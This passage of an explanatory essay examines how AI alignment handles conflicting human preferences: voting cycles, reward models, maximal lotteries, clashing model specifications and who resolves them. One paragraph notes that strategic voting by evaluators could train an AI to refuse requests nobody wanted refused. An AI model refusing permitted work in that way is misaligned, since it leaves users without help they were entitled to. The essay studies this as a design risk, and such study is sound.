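| 50 | 95% | 5% | under 0.01% |

At the highest setting, the AI's answers are very repeatable, but changing one of the voters' 69 comparisons can reverse them. Suppose one of the two voters who rank the options C, B, A comes to prefer B to C. B now has 25 points and C has 24, so their rewards swap and the retrained AI gives B 95% of the time. A user who asked the same question every day would have found the AI steady until the retraining, but someone forecasting its answer from an opinion poll would have had to get every ballot right.

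A real reward model is even less transparent because it uses one set of parameters to score every response to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues about a simple reward model that scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. For some sets of features and evaluators, the model scores one response below another even though everyone prefers the first. People could therefore be unanimous and still fail to predict what the AI would do.

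### Training that keeps the cycle

Other methods preserve the pairwise majorities and let the AI choose at random. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the possible responses so that, if we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, on average at least as many people prefer the first response as prefer the second.

The 23 voters prefer A to B by one vote, B to C by three and C to A by seven. Their maximal lottery gives A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. An AI that always gave A would beat the lottery by one vote with probability 7/11 and lose by seven votes with probability 1/11, so its average margin would be zero. The same is true of always giving B or always giving C.

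The lottery chooses C, which the reward model scored highest, only 9% of the time. It chooses A, which the reward model scored lowest, 27% of the time, because A is the only response that beats B.

Halpern and colleagues show that Nash learning, the game between two versions of the AI, has the maximal lottery as its solution for a single prompt if there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. They also report that Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee for average satisfaction when evaluators' choices respond sharply to how much they value each response. In that case, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to what the AI delivers is at least about twice as high for a reward model as for Nash learning.

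A randomising AI's next response is unpredictable, but anyone who knows the margins can work out how often it will give each response. These frequencies may also be steadier than a reward model's favourite. After the voter's change of mind about B and C, the lottery gives A 38% of the time, B 54% and C 8%. This is a moderate shift, whereas the strongly trained reward model switched from C to B. Other changes have a larger effect on the lottery. For example, if one of the voters who ranked A, B, C on the original ballots had swapped A and B instead, B would have beaten both of the others and the lottery would have given B every time. Near-duplicates can cause trouble here too, because a copy that differs very slightly may change the lottery, although an exact copy does not.

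Whether the remaining randomness matters depends on the use. People who ask for a poem may like variety. But two applicants with identical cases will object if one gets a permit and the other doesn't, so a permit office would have to make the random choice once, record the result and apply it to everyone.

### How often to expect a cycle

If three evaluators each rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6% of the time. A language model can produce far more than three responses. A set of 100 responses contains 161,700 groups of three, and if the rankings are again random, about 9,000 of those groups would form cycles on average.

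*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves a more general result that allows some rankings to be more likely than others. With at least three evaluators, the chance that their majority preferences contain no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. A reward model can represent those preferences exactly only if they contain no cycle, so it will almost always misrepresent some of them.

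A cycle among poor responses does no harm if another response beats them all, so the same work also calculates how often one response wins a majority against every alternative. With three evaluators, a hundred times as many responses makes such a winner about a tenth as likely, and the decline is steeper with larger panels. An AI trained by Nash learning gives a single response when there is a winner. Otherwise, if there are no exact ties, it spreads its choices over at least three responses.

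These theorems assume that evaluators' rankings are drawn independently from a broad range of possibilities. Real evaluators agree about a lot, for example that a correct proof is better than gibberish. If an odd number of evaluators differ only in how long they like a response to be, and each likes a response less the further it is from their ideal length, their majority preferences never form a cycle. The theorems give developers good reason to expect cycles somewhere in a large set of responses, but not among the few worth giving.

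### When written principles conflict

Developers also train models on a document of written principles, usually called a constitution or model specification, and these principles can contradict one another. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, tested whether such contradictions are associated with divergent behaviour.

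Researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a punchy paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly the answer favoured each value. Out of about 300,000 varied requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

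Zhang and colleagues then looked at five OpenAI models trained to follow the same published specification. Three judge models from different companies voted on whether each answer complied with the specification. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models comply | Some comply and some fail | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 22.8% | 1.1% |
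| High disagreement among the five | 17.9% | 77.0% | 5.1% |

When five models give quite different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules may be impossible to follow. In one such case, a user asked for information that could be dangerous but might also serve legitimate research. Refusing went against the principle of assuming good intentions, but answering went against the safety principles. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least.

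Contradictions of this kind can explain only a small part of the divergence. For most of the high-disagreement requests, at least one model gave an answer that complied with the specification, so the others could have too. For other requests, the specification didn't cover the point on which the models differed. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all five models rightly refused, but only some also suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges passed all of these answers.

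The judges also disagreed with one another, with any two reaching the same verdict on only about 68% to 77% of answers. If one judge's objection had been enough to fail an answer, the share of the most divisive requests that all five models failed would have been 49.4% instead of 9.7%. Some disputes were about what a principle meant. One judge thought a home-school science course without evolution or climate change was acceptable because nothing in it was false, while another thought the omissions made it inaccurate.

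*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the people who rate responses and the training algorithm determine how the conflict is resolved. Two models trained on the same text can therefore have different priorities. Each may still apply its own priorities consistently, like the clerk with his fixed order of rules. The stress test compared different models, so it is evidence that reading a specification is often not enough to predict what a model trained on it will do. To find out whether a single model is erratic, a tester has to ask it the same question many times.

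### Whether a model's own preferences are stable

*Utility Engineering* found very few preference cycles in the largest models. It asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty, and then repeated the questions with the options in reverse order. From the answers, it estimated an average value for each outcome and how much that value varied. On this account, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time can have a stable preference for A, plus some random error.

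Repetition is necessary because random error alone can produce cycles. If a model has no preference among three outcomes and picks at random in each of the three comparisons, it will produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Such a cycle will usually vanish when someone repeats the comparisons, whereas the 23 voters' cycle would appear in every recount.

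As models became more capable, the estimated values predicted their choices more accurately. Models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, which is the highest level of coherence. The values predicted less accurately what models said when they could answer freely. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they valued most a little over 60% of the time.

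In the same work, researchers tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. They took profiles from United States census data, had a language model play the citizens, and trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the distribution of their answers. No actual citizens deliberated. The model agreed with the simulated majority on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards. Its rate of acting on its own highest values in open questions fell slightly, from 36.6% to 30.0%. The experiment suggests that a model can learn a group's preferences well enough to apply them to new questions. It is weaker evidence about incoherent groups, because the score covers one pair of options at a time, and a model could match every majority even if those majorities formed a cycle.

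Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that such methods reveal a model's values. *Utility Engineering* had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries. It showed unequal preferences on a four-point scale that required a preference, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale with a neutral option.

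The neutral answers are also coherent. Completeness allows ties, so a model that values all lives equally can meet the standard as well as one that ranks them. The result therefore does more damage to the claim that the unequal values were the model's own than to the claim that its values were coherent. It also shows that a forced choice can make indifference look like a preference.

Khan and colleagues found similar effects in five models. When they reversed the order of the possible answers to survey questions, or asked for a number instead of a phrase, the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between people in different countries. They had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so chance is unlikely to explain the shifts. The models were responding to the format, which should have made no difference. A person could have predicted a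 model's answer by knowing the format, but not from its answers in another format alone. Khan and colleagues allow that models may be more stable in particular circumstances, and they recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results.

### Random error in long tasks

The most direct recent measurements concern random error. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided a model's error into bias, the error in its average answer, and variance, the scatter of its answers around that average. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong option, to 1, for a model whose errors all come from scatter.

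Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so to separate length from difficulty, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate.

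On easy general-knowledge questions, variance made up a smaller share of the errors in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues still conclude that when advanced AIs fail at complex tasks, the failures will tend to look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

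Critics objected to that conclusion and to the word "incoherent", which the first version used without qualification. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM points out that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, although it hardly ever made a mistake. A broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that their measure covers only whether errors agree across repeated attempts, not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within one attempt fit together. A second post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that the experiments do not settle the conclusion drawn from them. The finding about length is firmer, and it supports the modest prediction that a model's individual mistakes on long tasks will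 be hard to foresee.

The main tests had right answers, such as the correct option or code that passes its checks, so the scatter didn't come from public disagreement. An AI serving people who agreed about everything could be just as erratic. Averaging helps with this kind of error. When Hägele and colleagues combined several answers from one model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An AI that acts in the world can seldom use averaging, because it cannot undo an action and try again. Averaging also doesn't resolve conflicts of value.

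## What it costs in legitimacy to impose coherence

When the public's values conflict, a developer who makes them coherent has to overrule some of the people who expressed them. A decision is legitimate if the people subject to it have reason to accept it even when they disagree. The people overruled may have such a reason, but they will want to know who chose the procedure and what anyone gained from it.

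### Which majority loses

In the safe-and-helpful case, majorities judged that the output was safe, that it was helpful and that the AI should withhold it. Any complete and consistent set of answers contradicts at least one of these majorities.

| Procedure | What the AI does | Majority it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Gives the output | Evaluators 1 and 2, who would withhold it |
| Conclusion-based, with no view on the premises | Withholds the output | None |
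| Conclusion-based, with "unhelpful" as the reason | Withholds the output | Evaluators 2 and 3, who think it is helpful |
| Conclusion-based, with "unsafe" as the reason | Withholds the output | Evaluators 1 and 3, who think it is safe |
| Distance-based | Depends on how the developer breaks the tie | One of the three, depending on the tie-break |

The conclusion-based procedure overrules nobody as long as the AI has no collective reason for its decision, but if the AI names a fault in the output, it contradicts a majority.

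Each consistent set of answers that overrules only one majority matches one evaluator's own view. Adopting it gives that evaluator everything she wanted and contradicts each of the other two on two questions.

Choosing a voting rule raises a similar problem. Conitzer and colleagues apply three well-known rules to the same 23 ballots and get three different winners.

| Rule | Ranking | Majorities it overrules |
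|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A | The 13 who prefer B to C and the 12 who prefer A to B |
| Instant runoff | A, B, C | The 15 who prefer C to A |
| Ranked pairs | B, C, A | The 12 who prefer A to B |

Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to those voters' next choices. C has the fewest, with six, so it drops out. Four of its ballots go to A and two go to B, and A wins by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. It accepts C over A and B over C, then skips A over B, so B wins.

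Each rule has a respectable defence. The Borda count uses the full ranking on every ballot, instant runoff gives priority to first choices, and ranked pairs overrules the narrowest majority. A developer who has seen the ballots and wants A to win can therefore recommend instant runoff with a good reason. Announcing the rule before anyone votes removes most of this power, although a developer with an accurate opinion poll could still guess who would win.

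Voters can also exploit a rule once they know it. Under the Borda count, C beats B by 25 points to 24. B wins instead if two of the nine voters who rank the options B, C, A pretend to rank them B, A, C, which takes two points from C.

Ratings create the same temptation. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. If she reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to the 3 she wanted. The median would stay at 6 whatever she reported. But the median removes the incentive to misreport only when people rate something on a single scale and want the result to be close to their own rating. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every reasonable rule for choosing among three or more options sometimes rewards people for misreporting their preferences.

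### Steering the premises

Under a premise-based procedure, whoever writes the questions can change the answer without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the evaluators agree that an output is safe if its information is harmless or if anyone could easily find it elsewhere. Evaluator 1 thinks the information is harmless but hard to find, Evaluator 2 thinks it is harmful and hard to find, and Evaluator 3 thinks it is harmful but easy to find. These opinions are consistent with the answers they have already given about safety.

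| Questions | Majority answers | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Give it? | No | Withholds the output |
| Safe? Helpful? | Yes, yes | Gives the output |
| Harmless? Easy to find? Helpful? | No, no, yes | Withholds the output |

The majority for "safe" disappears in the last row because its two members have different reasons. A developer can defend the first questionnaire because it covers the decision itself, the second because it uses the rule everyone accepts, and the third because it gives the most detailed reasons.

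Members can also change the result by voting dishonestly. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) describes a tenure committee in which one member thinks a candidate is good at both research and teaching, another faults only her teaching, and a third faults only her research. If they vote honestly on each premise, majorities approve both her research and her teaching, and she gets tenure. But the second member can prevent this by also voting against her research.

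Moen finds that what the members care about affects the decision more than the procedure does. If they care mainly about the outcome, the candidate fails under the premise-based, conclusion-based and distance-based procedures. If they care mainly about having the group adopt their views on research and teaching, she succeeds under all three, because members misreport their views on tenure where necessary. Moen assumes that members know how the others will vote. Evaluators who work separately usually don't, but people running an organised campaign could find out or make a good guess.

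*Collective agency and positive political theory* describes the same tactic in a dispute over whether a parliament should have two chambers. The paper predicts that reactionaries who oppose a second chamber will deny that it would be stabilising, even though they believe it would. Radicals also oppose a second chamber, but they accept that stability would be a good enough reason to have one, so the paper predicts that they will deny that stability is a good enough reason. Together, the two groups defeat the proposal because each rejects a premise it believes.

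Strategic voting can remove a contradiction. If evaluators 1 and 2 each misreport the premise they accept, majorities will vote that the output is unsafe, that it is unhelpful, and that the AI should withhold it. These answers are consistent, but the first two are the opposite of what most evaluators believe. An AI that learned from these votes would misjudge what people consider safe, and might refuse later requests that nobody wanted it to refuse. Premise-based decisions are easier to challenge because the reasons for them are published, but in this case those reasons would be pretexts.

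### Manipulating the values that go in

People can also change the result before anyone combines the votes. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Seth Baum (2024) identifies three decisions behind any claim about what a society values: who counts as a member, how to find out what members value, and how to combine their values. A designer can bias the first by counting only allies, the second by asking loaded questions, and the third by grouping people as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts.

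The bias is hard to detect because many of the options are ethically defensible. Baum points out that a designer can find a defensible option that gives the result she wants and then defend it on principle. He compares this to authoritarian governments holding sham elections to appear legitimate.

Outsiders can also hack the system, deceive its designers or spread disinformation among the people whose values it measures. In Baum's most extreme case, an AI follows the combined values of everyone currently alive, which gives a ruthless group an incentive to kill its opponents. If AI systems counted as members, someone could copy one many times and outvote everyone else.

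Some ways of imposing coherence make small manipulations more effective. Suppose three million people are split evenly among the views of the three evaluators, and the developer uses the distance-based procedure. The three views still tie. One extra account that copies evaluator 3 would make the AI release the output, and one that copies evaluator 1 would make it withhold the output. An AI that settled each question separately would be much harder to manipulate, because each majority has two million people against one million. A premise-based procedure would be equally resistant to fake accounts, but whoever wrote the premises could still manipulate it.

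Changing people's values isn't always wrong. Baum notes that teaching and honest argument also change them, and that people rely on open debate to improve their opinions. Designers therefore need a standard to tell good influence from bad. They cannot get that standard from the public's combined values, because those values depend on which influences the designers allow.

### The case that people are owed consistency

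Ronald Dworkin took the opposing view in *Law's Empire* (1986), arguing that a government owes its citizens consistency even when they disagree with one another. He considered what he called checkerboard laws, which settle a dispute about principle by treating similar cases differently on arbitrary grounds. For example, a legislature divided over abortion might allow it for women born in even years and forbid it for women born in odd years.

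1. Such a law seems fair as a way of sharing political power, since each side gets part of what it wants instead of one side winning everything.
2. Justice doesn't clearly count against it. Someone who thinks that banning abortion is unjust should prefer this law to a complete ban, and someone who thinks abortion is wrong should prefer it to complete permission.
3. Yet most people would reject it, even as a second-best compromise.
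4. There must therefore be another political ideal that explains why. Dworkin called it integrity, and it requires a state to act on a single coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right.

He compared the last step to how astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from the movements of other planets. He also limited the argument to matters of principle. People accept it when a city bans parking on alternate sides of a street on alternate days, even though the choice of days is arbitrary.

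The fourth step is the weakest, because another ideal might explain why people reject these laws. Westmoreland rejects Dworkin's claim that only integrity condemns this kind of unequal treatment. If an ordinary duty to treat people equally already rules out the birth-year law, the example doesn't show that a state also owes its citizens a coherent set of principles.

For an AI, "consistency" could mean any of three things that people might be owed:

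- Equal treatment: users who make the same request in the same circumstances get the same answer.
- Consistent outcomes: the AI's decisions don't undo one another, as they would if it withheld a document from users but published it elsewhere.
- Consistent principles: one set of reasons justifies all the AI's decisions.

The birth-year law directly supports only the demand for equal treatment, not the demand for consistent principles that Dworkin wanted to establish, because the objection is to the arbitrary line it draws between women. The Supreme Court's decision in *Tidewater* shows the difference. Every resident of the District of Columbia got the same right to sue in federal court, so the Court treated them equally, but a majority of the justices rejected each of the two grounds for that right. Similarly, an AI that follows the evaluators' vote and withholds the disputed output from everyone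 can meet the first two standards without having a collective reason for withholding it.

Even if Dworkin is right, integrity doesn't determine which principles to adopt. Each evaluator's set of answers is coherent, so the AI could act on any one of them and still satisfy integrity. Integrity gives the two evaluators whose answers aren't chosen a reason to accept that the AI follows one coherent set, but they can still ask why it follows someone else's.

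Kornhauser and Sager discussed integrity in group decisions in *The Many as One* (2004). The ideal is hard to apply in their original court case because the defendant has a claim to the outcome that most judges thought right, but people in later cases have a claim to principles they can rely on. The claims of an AI's current and future users can conflict in the same way.

*A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) quotes Kornhauser and Sager's earlier admission that "we have no clear understanding of how a court should proceed". In 1993 they suggested a "metavote", in which the judges give reasons and vote on which procedure to use in the case before them. This makes the choice of procedure explicit, but members who care only about the result can vote for whichever procedure produces it. Evaluators 1 and 2 both want the AI to withhold the output, so they would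 vote for the conclusion-based procedure.

Dworkin's argument also concerns a political community that uses force against its own members, so it applies more directly to an AI that decides who gets building permits than to a chatbot that people can easily replace. A company may still owe its customers consistent principles if it has promised consistency.

### What people accept

Experiments suggest that people have no settled view about which procedure is right. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007), Bonnefon asked 1,092 people how seven administrators should decide whether to move an employee to a new job. The job required two qualities. Four administrators thought the employee had the first and four thought he had the second, but only two thought he had both.

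Bonnefon varied whether people wanted the job and whether the two qualities often go together. The table shows the share of participants who preferred separate votes on each quality, a procedure that would give the employee the job.

| | Young and trilingual | Young with strong management experience |
|---|---|---|
| A job nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
| A much coveted job | 50% | 52% |

People were more willing to accept separate votes when those votes helped the employee. They were also slightly more willing when the two qualities seldom go together, perhaps because they didn't expect to find anyone who clearly had both. Most people found a single vote simpler, and how simple they found each procedure mattered much more than either factor. It explained about 16% of the variation in preferences, compared with 1.5% for whether people wanted the job and 0.5% for the combination of qualities.

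A later study shows that the same person may switch procedures when the wording changes. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) gave 260 people a similar set of votes on whether an employee was "competent" and "motivated". They later saw the same pattern of votes with the words "incompetent" and "unmotivated". The share who reached the conclusion supported by the separate votes on each trait was 61% with the first wording and only 45% with the second.

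Another 244 people judged whether an employee was competent or motivated. The votes were arranged so that a single vote produced a yes and separate votes produced a no. When the wording was positive, 57% followed the single vote, compared with 44% when it was negative. In both experiments, participants tended to choose whichever procedure gave the employee the better result. They always saw the positive version first, so the order may have had some effect.

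Bonnefon suggests a sensible explanation. People may worry more about wrongly saying no than wrongly saying yes when they judge whether someone is competent, and the reverse when they judge whether someone is incompetent. They would then choose the procedure that makes the more worrying mistake less likely. He couldn't tell whether they did this deliberately. If they didn't, anyone who controls the wording of the question can influence which procedure they approve.

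These participants were judging other people's votes and had not been overruled themselves. Research on mock juries comes closer to testing whether losers accept a decision. Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, describes an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda in which some juries discussed the facts of a case before their members committed to a verdict. Members of these juries were more satisfied with the decision, even if they disagreed with it. This favours starting from premises when people can discuss them together, but people who compare an AI's responses on their own don't have that discussion. Bonnefon also noticed in pilot tests that many people couldn't apply the premise-based procedure correctly when he asked them to, so people who approve a procedure in a survey may not understand what it would do.

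### Who resolves the contradictions in practice

AI companies have asked the public about their models' values, but company staff have usually resolved the conflicts. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform that groups people who vote alike.

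Collective Constitutional AI favoured statements that had support in both of the main groups Polis found. It scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. A statement that 90% of each group accepted would score 81%, while one that everybody in the first group and half the second accepted would score 50%. Researchers then removed duplicates, merged similar statements and rewrote them for training. They published the votes and the finished constitution, so outsiders could check much of this work.

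Leaving out divisive statements removes many obvious contradictions but not all the conflicts between popular principles, and training deals with those less visibly. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, the standard method repeatedly picks a principle from the constitution and asks the model to revise its answer to fit it. If two principles conflict in a particular case, the one the method picks shapes that revision. The finished model will strike some balance between them that no participant has voted on.

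OpenAI used public input differently in 2025. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible responses to sensitive requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Its staff decided which changes to make. They adopted some, rejected or postponed others, and published an account of their decisions.

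Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 is a company document. According to the Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), more than a dozen outsiders reviewed it, including a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had been open that this was not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

| Project | What outsiders did | Who resolved conflicts | What outsiders could see |
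|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Proposed and voted on principles | Researchers, then the training process | The votes and the finished constitution, but not how training balanced its principles |
| Model Spec survey, 2025 | Ranked responses | OpenAI staff | The proposed changes and what OpenAI decided |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Reviewed the document | Anthropic | The finished document |

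### Choosing among whole constitutions

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (June 2026), Kevin Frazier proposed giving more of this power to citizens. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would train for three months, then serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models. It would choose from drafts submitted by AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The US government would buy only models that followed one of the three, but companies could sell other models elsewhere.

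This approach avoids the contradictions that clause-by-clause voting can produce, because a single author can resolve conflicts within a draft before the council sees it. Councillors can then compare the drafts. Frazier would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, check them for missing parts and undue risks.

However, the winning document may contain clauses that most councillors oppose. Suppose constitutions X and Y differ on three equally important clauses, and each councillor prefers the one that matches her views on more of those clauses.

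| Councillors | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | Preferred constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | X | X | Y | X |
| 20 | X | Y | X | X |
| 20 | Y | X | X | X |
| 40 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y (60 to 40) | Y (60 to 40) | Y (60 to 40) | X (60 to 40) |

The council prefers X even though a majority prefers Y's version of every disputed clause. Voting theorists call this the Ostrogorski paradox. The council's constitution is coherent, but supporters of the constitution can't claim that most councillors favoured any of the disputed clauses.

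Majority preferences can also form a cycle among whole documents, even if each document is coherent. Suppose 35 councillors rank three constitutions X, Y, Z, 33 rank them Y, Z, X, and 32 rank them Z, X, Y. X then beats Y by 67 votes to 33, Y beats Z by 68 to 32, and Z beats X by 65 to 35.

Frazier's council could avoid this cycle by selecting all three. The problem returns if everybody likes a fourth constitution best. The council then has two places left for X, Y and Z, and a majority prefers whichever one it leaves out to one of the two it selects. It would need a rule to break the cycle, and whoever chose that rule would have some control over the result.

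Allowing three constitutions also lets each company train its model on whichever suits it best. This leaves room for disagreement, but two government offices might use models with different principles to make the same kind of decision. If one office refused an application that the other would have approved, the applicant could make much the same complaint as the women under Dworkin's checkerboard law. Later councils could also amend the constitutions, and if they voted on each amendment separately, they could bring back the contradictions that choosing whole documents had avoided.

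### Whether public involvement justifies the result

Asking the public doesn't by itself make an AI's values legitimate. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) separates the technical problem of making an AI follow certain values from the problem of deciding what those values should be. Human feedback and written constitutions address the first. A company can use either to implement the opinions of experts or of the public, so training on human feedback gives an AI no democratic standing.

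One argument for democracy is that it leads to better decisions. People may know their own interests better than experts do, and large groups can be more accurate than individuals. But people sometimes vote against their own interests, and the theorem about large groups assumes that there is a correct answer. Steingrüber and Baum point out that this assumption fits poorly with the uncertainty about values that leads many people to favour democracy. Experts could also gain this accuracy by voting among themselves.

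If nobody can prove which values are correct, whoever sets an AI's values may be forcing them on others without justification. Giving everyone affected a say might provide that justification. Steingrüber and Baum use the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The refusal coerces a user only if she can't easily buy meat another way, such as at a shop or through a different assistant. She couldn't avoid it if everyone had to shop through the same assistant.

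Even where there is coercion, a democratic process needs rules, and some people may reasonably reject them. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. Voting on the rules may not settle the disagreement. If the 23 voters know that instant runoff will choose A, ranked pairs will choose B, and the Borda count will choose C, and they care only about the winner, they will rank the rules as they rank the options. Majorities will then prefer instant runoff to ranked pairs, ranked pairs to the Borda count, and the Borda count to instant runoff, which reproduces the original cycle.

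People could avoid this by agreeing on a rule before they know whom it will favour. But Steingrüber and Baum also worry that a divided public will agree on too little to guide an AI. Someone would then have to add more detailed principles, which might coerce people who disagree with them.

One alternative relies on expert judgment and wouldn't need a vote on values. An AI could assign a probability to each moral view, multiply it by how strongly that view favours an option, and choose the option with the highest total. Suppose it gives 60% to a view on which releasing an output scores 2, and 40% to one on which releasing it scores −10, while withholding it scores 0 on both. Releasing the output scores 1.2 − 4 = −2.8 overall, so the AI withholds it. This method produces a coherent ranking, but people whose views lose can ask who chose the probabilities and how anyone compared the strength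 of one moral view with another.

Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on experts alone or the public alone may not be enough, and they suggest combining the two and preventing any one AI from gaining a monopoly. Competition lets users who reject a chatbot's values switch to another, but it does little for the town with the reservoir, where all residents depend on the same water and therefore on whatever rule the AI uses to share it.
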